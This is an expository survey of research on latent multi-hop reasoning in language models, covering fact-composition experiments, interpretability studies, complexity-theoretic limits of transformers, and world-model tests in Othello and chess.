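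In more recent models, the gap shrinks somewhat with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that the gap across four tasks fell from 72 per cent in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter one, though the latter did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model. The gap was also smaller in models allowed to write out their reasoning. It was 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o, and 31 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

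*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 pairs of facts. The models got nearly all the individual facts right but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Their typical mistake was to answer with the bridge, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. This mistake could come from a two-step process that stopped after the first step, but a model that only combined clues would also make it whenever the link between Hamlet and Denmark was stronger than the effect of the word "capital".

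### Looking for Texas inside the model

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the bridge in three LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. For the Dallas question, their first test would convert the model's activity at the end of "the capital of the state containing Dallas" into logits, do the same for the phrase with Oakland in place of Dallas, and check whether "Texas" scored higher in the Dallas version. At the best layer, the right bridge scored higher in 71 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

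A model might recall Texas without using it. To test this, the researchers nudged the same activity in the direction that raised the score of "Texas" most steeply. If the model uses Texas to find the capital, its predictions should then move closer to those it makes for "the capital of Texas is". The predictions moved closer in 64 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 61 per cent in the largest, where chance was again 50 per cent. So larger models were better at recalling the bridge but no better at using it, which may be why Press and colleagues found that the gap didn't shrink.

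This test counts any movement in the right direction, however small, so it can show that a two-step path exists but not how much the answer depends on it. The results also vary widely around the averages, depending on the type of question. For questions about who founded the university a person attended, strengthening the bridge helped in more than 80 per cent of cases in all three models.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where in the network each step happens. They first removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording. For instance, if a model completes "the capital of Dallas is" with "Austin", it can answer without any mention of a state, so the question is no use as a test. For the remaining questions, they took the activity at the word corresponding to "Dallas" and inserted it into a separate prompt meant to make the model describe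 what the activity represents. If the model then wrote about the equivalent of Texas, the activity contained the bridge.

When the six tested models answered correctly, this method recovered the bridge in 46 to 75 per cent of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer tended to appear later, at the last word of the question. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 9 on average and the answer at layer 13 or 14.

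This order may explain the failures. If a model identifies Texas only after the layers that store state capitals have run, it can no longer retrieve the capital. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation with back-patching. They saved the activity from a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted it at an earlier layer, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. These figures are upper limits, because they counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a network with 32 layers has 496 pairs. With that many attempts, some correct answers could be luck. Estimating how many would require knowing how often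 back-patching produces a particular wrong answer, such as Sacramento.

Timing is probably not the only problem. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the two steps follow the order of the layers. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues (2025) in which the model found the bridge but gave it so much weight that it outscored the answer, which would explain replies like "Denmark".

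### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make the model output "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features barely changed, but the model's answer was no longer a capital.

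They then took the features for California from a question about the state containing Oakland. When they ran the Dallas question again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, the model answered "Sacramento". The question still mentioned Dallas, so a direct link from Dallas to its usual answer can't explain the change. This result meets the strict standard for an algorithm, at least for this question, because internal features correspond to the variable "state" and changing them has the right effect on the answer.

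Each step may still work by adding up clues. With Dallas suppressed, the model kept naming state capitals, so the word "capital" seems to raise the scores of many capitals at once, and Texas then singles out one. If so, the lookup would be a small bag of heuristics inside a fixed sequence of steps.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path. A blog post about their work, *claude thoughts*, describes it as a direct link from the Dallas features to the features for saying "Austin". The swap shows only that the California features could outweigh this shortcut at the strength the researchers chose, and doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes. The researchers sometimes had to use greater strength when the replacement wasn't a US state.

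### Facts that no document connects

Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so it is hard to rule out a shortcut for this question. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained models on 693 pairs, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. Each fact was in a separate document, and no earlier text mentioned these people. Only Hay connects Russ with Showing, so a model can't have memorised the answer, learned a direct association or guessed the most famous candidate.

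The models could also learn the task from examples, because the training data included the two-hop questions and their answers for 450 of the pairs, both with and without written steps. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs, for which the models had seen only the single facts.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could generally combine them when they wrote "Hay" first. Without that step, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could also check each answer's probability in the two open models, and the right city was hardly more probable than one taken at random from the other answers. So these two models seem to have had no information about the right answer, rather than narrowly missing it.

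If the only problem were that the facts were stored in the wrong layers, as in the explanation by Biran and colleagues, about half the pairs should have been in the right order by chance, and accuracy should have been about 50 per cent. To make sure, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store the marriages in its first 12 layers and the birthplaces in the next 12, but it still couldn't combine them. Rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge internally didn't help either.

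The models did have some success when the two facts were in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. Success with a shared document is weak evidence of composition, because training on "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" together may teach the model a direct link from Russ to Showing, as Balesni and colleagues point out. Ordinary text could teach a direct link from Dallas to Austin in the same way.

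Balesni and colleagues' best evidence that models can combine facts comes from pairing one invented fact with one real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. No document links Nadia with Scala's creator, so the model has to connect them through Scala. Without written steps, it answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with about 65 per cent of questions about the real fact alone. The first version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse*, emphasised the complete failure when both facts were invented. The revised version concludes that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, and warns against relying too heavily on either kind of result.

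### Facts a model can state but not use

Balesni and colleagues suspected that training teaches a model to output "Hay" in a form it can't use as the input to another lookup. Shi (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. A model trained to believe that Dallas is now in California may answer "California" when asked for the state, but still answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

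Shi studied changes of this kind, such as giving a person a new citizenship, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models combined two of their original facts in 51 to 54 per cent of test questions, but combined a newly trained fact with an old one in only about 30 per cent. After the training, the models' internal activity for the phrase corresponding to "the state containing Dallas" was about as far from "California" as before.

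Shi then replaced that activity with the original model's activity when it reads the new entity's name in a plain sentence. Accuracy rose from 21–28 per cent to 35–55 per cent, depending on the model and how it had learned the fact. When Shi inserted the activity for the old entity or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20 per cent. In a related experiment on unedited models, inserting the right bridge helped only in the early and middle layers, which supports Biran and colleagues' view that a bridge can appear too late to help.

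Finally, Shi trained the models so that the phrase itself produced the right activity. The models then combined new facts with old ones in 62 to 71 per cent of the questions, more often than they had combined their original facts. The training included no two-hop questions, so the models must already have been able to do the second lookup but had been getting the wrong input. The bridges in these experiments were real things that the models already had facts about, so the results don't explain why models fail completely when both facts are invented.

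### Recent models and longer chains

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that future language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models up to late 2025 on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few documents are likely to connect Tesla with radon. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5 per cent.

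The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of two models from the group tested. "Filler" means the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60 | 34 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7 per cent right with two facts and 3.9 per cent with three. No model did clearly better than chance with four. The Gemini results are less certain because Gemini's developer doesn't let users switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

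The filler has no useful content, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Each position passes through the same number of layers, so filler allows more parallel work but not a longer chain of steps. Since the filler helped so much, these models weren't failing only because they ran out of layers.

Greenblatt also compared questions that need several facts at once with questions that need one fact to find another. Claude Opus 4.5 got 86 per cent right and Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent when asked to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age when he died. They got 7 and 36 per cent when they had to use the sum to look up a third fact, the name of the element with that atomic number.

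When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-step questions. One forward pass therefore has enough layers for at least three lookups in a row. The hard part is retrieving the facts from memory at the right point and in a form the next step can use.

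In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) also put all the necessary information in the prompt. Their problems state, for example, that A is true and B is false, define C as "not A or not B", and ask for the value of C. Harder versions require the model to work out an intermediate value first. They replaced the model's activity for each part of the prompt with its average, one layer at a time. This did the most damage in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the logical expression and in late layers for the question. The order was the same in four models when the prompt gave the expression before the facts.

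So the order of the stages doesn't simply follow the order of the text, which is some evidence for a definite procedure. But Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that a model answered correctly both as written and after they altered a fact to reverse the answer. When the facts came first, Llama-3.1-8B got both versions right for 38 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Many of its successes may therefore have been luck, and the analysis doesn't cover how the models fail.

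Smaller models have much more trouble with chains of facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model was almost perfect at giving a person's birth year in one step, but most were close to random guessing when they had to go through an intermediate person. Only 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50 per cent, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

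### Which facts combine

Two kinds of evidence can distinguish composition from co-occurrence. The first is success on questions whose starting point and answer never appear together in the training text, as with Balesni and colleagues' questions about Nadia. The second is an experiment in which changing the bridge inside the model changes the answer to match, as in the Texas–California swap. Each of these examples provides only one kind of evidence. Shi's edited facts come closest to providing both.

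Shortcuts nevertheless account for much of what models appear to do. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed questions with direct links between the starting point and the answer. They also cite an arithmetic study by Lin and colleagues (2025), in which models often treated operations as if their order didn't matter. This worked for problems in a fixed format, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

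*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), a follow-up to the 2024 study of LLaMA-2 by several of the same researchers, excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80 per cent of the time when the bridge between them was a country, but only 5 per cent when it was a year.

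Adding up clues from the question can't easily explain the 80 per cent, because the clues have no direct link to the answer. But a general procedure for looking up one fact and using it to find another should work for years as well as for countries, if the model has both facts. The difference may arise because models learn many narrow two-step paths, each for a kind of combination that was common in training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also attributes the limits to the training data, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models combine facts reliably only when the second step resembles that data. Such paths would be narrow, like heuristics, but each would have steps in a fixed order, unlike the rules in a bag.

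Shi's results suggest another explanation, that the second lookup is fairly general but works only if the first step produces the bridge in the right form. Models may produce that form well for countries but badly for years. Shi's patching method could help decide between the two explanations. If inserting a correctly represented year made the second step work, the problem would be how the model represents the bridge. Otherwise, the model would lack a path for that kind of question.

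## Theory and small trained models: what one forward pass can compute and learn

None of the models Greenblatt tested could reliably connect four remembered facts without writing out intermediate steps. This may be partly because a forward pass has the same number of layers however many steps a problem needs. Theorists have studied what such a network could compute with the best possible weights. This work doesn't establish what networks actually learn in training, which researchers have studied by training small networks on simple tasks.

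### The limits of fixed depth

In computer science, a circuit is a network of simple gates that turn bits into other bits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. A gate that takes a majority vote is one example. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

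Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. They let the number of bits in each number grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, to about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million, which is enough to identify any position in the text.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs work. The proofs replace each part of a transformer layer with a small stack of gates that computes the same function. Attention averages over many positions, which requires threshold gates, but the depth of the stack doesn't grow with input length. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the whole circuit also has a fixed depth.

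The result depends on the assumed precision. If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, transformers fall into a weaker class, AC0, which does not even include majority vote. With unlimited precision and unlimited written steps, they can carry out any computation a computer can.

TC0 looks much smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. But in August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether the two classes are the same as an open question. Most claims about what transformers can't do are therefore conditional. In the table, NC1, NL, P and NP each contain TC0 and all the classes before them.

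| Problem | A transformer can't solve it in one pass for all inputs if |
|---|---|
| Tracking the state of any machine with finitely many states | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether one-way roads lead from one place to another | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Solving a system of linear equations | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP |

Most experts believe these conjectures, but expert belief in this field has recently been a less reliable guide. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another standard conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which led him to lower his confidence that P and NP differ from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 per cent after both companies released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, though neither the refutation nor the proofs are about TC0.

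Even if every conjecture in the table is true, the limits rule out only exact solutions that work for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer could still solve these problems when the input is short. The bound also doesn't imply that transformers use heuristics rather than algorithms, because TC0 circuits can solve some problems exactly.

### What written steps add

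Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer get past the limit of its fixed depth, because the network runs again for each step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute. The table combines their results with a tighter limit from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey for the second row.

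| Number of written steps | Example for 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC0 |
| Logarithm of the input's length | about 10 | Still at most TC0 |
| Proportional to the input's length | 1,000 | Any machine with finitely many states, and possibly more |
| Any fixed power of the input's length | 1,000,000 for the square | Exactly P |

To prove the results in the last two rows, they showed how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time as it moves along a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get that position, then attends to the last step at which the machine was there and reads off what it wrote. This procedure can run any program,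 even though it uses attention only to add and look things up.

The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Running a million forward passes through a large model to answer one 1,000-token question would also take a great deal of compute.

### How much one layer can fetch

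Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, found a limit that doesn't rest on any conjecture, though it covers only a single attention layer. The prompt contains n facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and n facts such as "Helen is a doctor", and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has H attention heads, each of which outputs d numbers with a precision of p bits. It can't answer all such questions correctly if

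H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof represents the layer as people sending messages. Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to give the answer. Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message has to cover everyone on the list. There are nⁿ ways to assign n professions to n people, so specifying one takes n log₂ n bits.

An attention head can't carry that much. Its output is a weighted average, and the list of professions contributes only d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator. Across all H heads, that is H(d + 1)p bits. If this is too few, two different lists must produce the same message, and Xavier gives the same answer for both, even when they differ on Helen.

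Take a layer with 32 heads that each output 128 numbers of 16 bits. The left side of the formula is 66,048, so the limit applies once the list has more than about 5,300 people. Peng and colleagues also prove that, if every list is equally likely, the share of wrong answers is at least

(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

For 10,000 people, this layer would get at least 17 per cent of the questions wrong.

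Peng and colleagues note that the proof hardly depends on the first fact, about John's mother. The task is difficult because the layer has to retrieve a profession before identifying whose profession to retrieve. With more layers, the model can find Helen first and then look up her profession, so the limit no longer applies.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the argument to any fixed number of layers, again without relying on an unproven conjecture. The task is to compute a chain of L functions, each of which uses the result of the one before. A transformer with L layers can't do this unless its size grows as a power of the prompt's length. The task becomes easy for a very small transformer with L + 1 layers, or for a one-layer transformer that can write down L steps. The proof relies on tokens in a language model being able to attend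 only to earlier tokens.

This shows that width can't efficiently replace depth, but it puts no practical limit on current models. The theorem applies when H × d × p is at most n raised to the power 1/2⁴ᴸ, where n is now the length of the prompt. For two layers of the size in the example, the prompt would need at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens.

Peng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the failures in *Faith and Fate*. They show that a computer could simulate a transformer's forward pass with memory that grows only logarithmically with the prompt's length. If a standard conjecture holds, that is too little memory to compute the output of an arbitrary network of operations, and they describe long multiplication as one such network.

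But multiplication is a special case that is much easier than the general problem. TC0 circuits can multiply whole numbers of any length, a standard result. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors can grow with the input. So fixed depth doesn't explain why GPT-4 so often failed at three-digit multiplication. Peng and colleagues describe complexity results like theirs as "mere warnings".

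### Many steps in a few layers

A network with 12 layers doesn't necessarily have to rely on heuristics for a problem with 100 steps, even though it can't carry out the steps one after another. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* by studying finite automata, machines that have a fixed set of states and change state in response to each input.

A light switch is a simple example. The light is off at first, each input is either "flip" or "leave", and the task is to determine whether the light is on after 100 inputs. One method is to update the state of the light after each input, which takes 100 steps. A transformer can instead count the flips and check whether the total is odd, using a single layer. Attention gathers the count from all the positions at once, and the MLP converts it into odd or even. Liu and colleagues call this a *shortcut*,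 meaning a solution that needs far fewer layers than the problem has steps. They focus mainly on shortcuts that don't need an enormously wide network.

They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut of this kind. Two flips in a row amount to "leave", and a flip followed by "leave" amounts to a flip. A network can therefore merge 100 inputs into 50 combined changes, then 25, and so on, until it reaches a single change after seven rounds. In general, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

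For many automata, the number of layers needn't grow with the input length, because the automata break down into counters and memory cells that a transformer can handle in a fixed number of layers. An exception is the automaton that tracks the order of five objects as they change places, which no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate at every length unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are the same.

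Liu and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using at most a million sequences of 100 inputs. That is a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the networks couldn't have memorised the answers. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was over 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But training was unstable, and many runs did much worse. The researchers found some attention heads that matched their theoretical constructions, but they don't claim that the networks use those constructions throughout.

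In training, each input for the light switch had a 50 per cent chance of being a flip. The networks' accuracy dropped as the share of flips moved away from half, and it dropped sharply on sequences longer than 100 inputs.

The counting method explains both failures. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the MLP has no general rule for telling odd numbers from even ones, so it stores the answer for each possible count. With the right answer for every count from 0 to 100, the shortcut is exact for all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 inputs, but it has no entry for 101 flips. A trained network may also lack entries within that range. The chance of 80 or more flips in 100 inputs is less than one in a billion, so a training set of a million sequences would almost certainly include no such count.

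A complete shortcut is an algorithm for inputs up to a certain length. An incomplete one is more like a heuristic, since it gives the right answer for common counts but is unreliable for rare ones. Both can fail on longer inputs, so that failure doesn't show which one a model has learned. This weakens one argument that larger models use heuristics, since an exact but limited method would also produce GPT-3's sharp drop on multiplications larger than those it was trained on.

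Older recurrent networks, which update a state after each input, had perfect accuracy on the longer sequences. Transformers matched this accuracy when Liu and colleagues trained them to write down each state and biased their attention towards recent tokens. Writing out the steps may not be enough on its own, since GPT-3 still failed on larger multiplications when it did so.

### From a table to a method

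A network can also change its method during training. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 23 hours, 15 + 12 is 4, because 27 is 4 past a full turn. Experimenters train a small network on some of the possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier findings in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that a network quickly gets all its training pairs right while still failing on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rises abruptly to near-perfect levels. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues examined transformers that had grokked and found that they place the numbers on circles and add them with the trigonometric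 identities of the Clock method.

The network therefore starts with memorisation and ends with something close to an algorithm. Its accuracy on the training pairs is perfect in both cases, so the change shows only in its accuracy on the held-out pairs. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign of a switch in method between the checkpoints they examined.

Kim and colleagues looked for grokking in a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They used the letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22. The network received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. They held out a tenth of the pairs from training, always including both orders of a pair, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. When each letter always had the same picture, the network memorised the training pairs first and learned to add much later.

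Its internal activity contains the multiplication step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. Attention first produces sines and cosines of the two separate numbers, a and b, at four main frequencies. At the next stage, products such as cos(wa) × sin(wb) dominate, where w sets the frequency. Kim and colleagues found that, in the directions corresponding to the correct answer, these products appear in the combinations and with the signs required by the identities for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

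Attention is a natural place for this multiplication because it multiplies the information at each position by a weight, so one factor can come from the information and the other from the weight. But a single-layer network that only does modular addition is much easier to interpret than GPT-J, and finding this step in the small network doesn't establish that GPT-J works the same way.

### Combining two skills

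Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer and a single MLP at the end, on a task that requires two skills. Given a line such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 =", the network has to find the number assigned to b, then add 19 to get 36. Addition is modulo 59, and there are 12 variables.

The training data left out about 30 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, to test whether the network would learn a general method. If it left out 1 + 3, it also left out c + 3 whenever c was 1. It also never showed certain variables in one of the two places in the sum. The trained network got 99.4 per cent of the unseen pairs right and 99.6 per cent of the sums with a variable in a new place. Networks that saw less than about a quarter of the possible pairs didn't learn to add the rest.

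The researchers traced the whole computation. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, and the equals sign picks up the names of the variables in the sum. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose variable name matches, and the MLP adds using waves like those in earlier networks. When they ran the adding part on its own, it got 99.94 per cent of all pairs right.

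When b is 17, the input to the MLP is almost the same for "b + 19" as for "17 + 19". So the network has one addition mechanism and a separate mechanism that supplies the numbers. Feucht and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same neurons to add plain numbers and months. Both cases fit an algorithm made of parts better than a bag of heuristics, since the lookup has to come before the addition and neither part can replace the other.

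The network learned addition first, within about 5,000 training steps, and the lookup in a sudden jump soon afterwards. Exoo and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this order in a simplified version of the network. Once the MLP can add, attending to the correct number immediately improves the answer, so training strengthens the right connection.

Until about step 15,000, the network failed completely when b was the second item in a sum with two variables, although it handled other variables well. The equals sign didn't attend to b strongly enough. The network had a general mechanism with one weak connection, which later training repaired. Someone who tested only its behaviour before then might have concluded that it had a separate rule for each variable.

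The researchers mainly analysed one training run, though a second showed the same sudden jumps at different times. Their task also puts the facts, such as "b = 17", in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them from memory, which is the hardest part of latent reasoning in large models.

### From small models to large ones

The theorems apply to every transformer that meets their assumptions, but findings about small trained networks may not hold for other networks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested one such finding on language models of increasing size.

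They started with small networks that had to learn 32 tasks at once. Each task has a number of features, and learning a feature reduces the error on that task by a certain amount. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which they define as

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces its error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common task makes up 90 per cent of the training data and has features worth 4 and 1, while a rare task makes up 10 per cent and has features worth 5 and 2. Multiplying each feature's worth by its task's share of the data gives utilities of 3.6 and 0.9 for the common task and 0.5 and 0.2 for the rare one. A network with room for two features learns only the common task. With room for three, it also learns part of the rare task. More training doesn't change this, even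 though a network of the same size could learn the rare task if trained on it alone.

In experiments, the small networks learned a little of the rare task each time it appeared, but lost it while training on the common tasks. Larger networks kept what they had learned and built on it the next time the rare task appeared.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Tasks also interfered with each other less in the larger models, as expected from the small networks.

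This result held across a thousandfold range of sizes, and it is a reason to be cautious about evidence from weak models. Pythia-6.9B's partial rules for subtraction, for example, may reflect competition with everything else in its training text rather than a limit on what transformers can learn. A larger model might learn the missing parts. By the same reasoning, even a very large model may have only partial solutions for tasks that are rare enough in its training data.

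Particular methods are less likely to carry over. Kim and colleagues leave open how far their mechanism extends beyond modular addition, which is unusually well suited to circles. When numbers wrap around at 23, a position on a circle of period 23 determines the whole answer. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so circles for the last digit aren't enough to determine the answer.

A language model may not add the way a small network would, even for months, which wrap around after December. Llama-3.1-8B appears to rely on the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition instead of rotating around a circle with 12 positions.

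## Games, maps and poems: tests for world models and look-ahead

Games, routes and rhymes are better tests of search than adding 36 and 59, which doesn't require a choice between moves. The right choice in these tasks often depends on what comes later. Researchers have used them to look for a *world model*, an internal representation of the situation a network is dealing with, such as the position of the discs on a board. They have also looked for signs that a network works out later steps or compares alternatives, since it can have an accurate world model without doing either.

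### An accurate board built from local rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so it can completely rearrange the board, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out.

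OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained only on lists of random legal Othello moves, without the rules or any image of the board. Even so, only about one in 10,000 of its top predictions is an illegal move. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes two studies of the network's internal activity. Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could read the state of every square from this activity. When they altered the activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed accordingly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a much simpler probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white.

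Later studies repeated the experiment on other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a single-layer network represented the board, but only deeper networks used that representation to predict moves.

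None of this explains how the network computes the state of the board. In 2024 a group of researchers traced part of the process and found many narrow rules. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", since the new disc has probably flipped the line. The same pattern one row down needs a different rule. The rule is also sometimes wrong, because it doesn't depend on who owns the discs, and the network then needs more layers to get the squares right.

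Other neurons convert the board into legal moves. Neurons in just three of the network's eight layers detected 75 per cent of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal almost perfectly. When the researchers switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5 points, while other moves hardly changed. A few neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is a useful clue because corners and edges are more often legal late in the game.

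The researchers' best guess was that OthelloGPT is a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm. Independent heuristics can still produce an accurate board, because several rules that push a square towards "yours" can outweigh one mistaken rule that pushes it towards "mine". The accuracy of a world model therefore doesn't show how a network computes it.

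The transformer architecture prevents OthelloGPT from updating the previous board after each move, as a person would. OthelloGPT completes its board only in the middle layers, and the early layers at the next move can't use those layers' output. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, it has to estimate the board from the whole list of moves at once.

The second stage, which derives legal moves from the board, is closer to an algorithm. If neurons detected all 1,036 patterns without error on a correct board, together they would determine exactly which moves are legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as computing the board first and then the moves, although the 2024 analysis found no sharp boundary between the two steps. In both accounts, OthelloGPT uses rules to represent the current position. Its training games consisted of random moves,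 so they contained no strategy to learn, and looking ahead would not have improved its predictions.

### Grandmaster chess from one move at a time

Looking ahead helps in chess, and the strongest chess programs search through many possible continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without such a search.

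The researchers took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and, at 50 milliseconds each, took nearly 9,000 days of computing. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, they ran the transformer once for each legal move and chose the move with the highest prediction.

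The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of a test set of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions were in the training data.

Its results against other programs were weaker. On Lichess it was rated only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while bots play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also held a tournament between programs, with these results:

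| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, network that picks moves | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, network that evaluates positions | No | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
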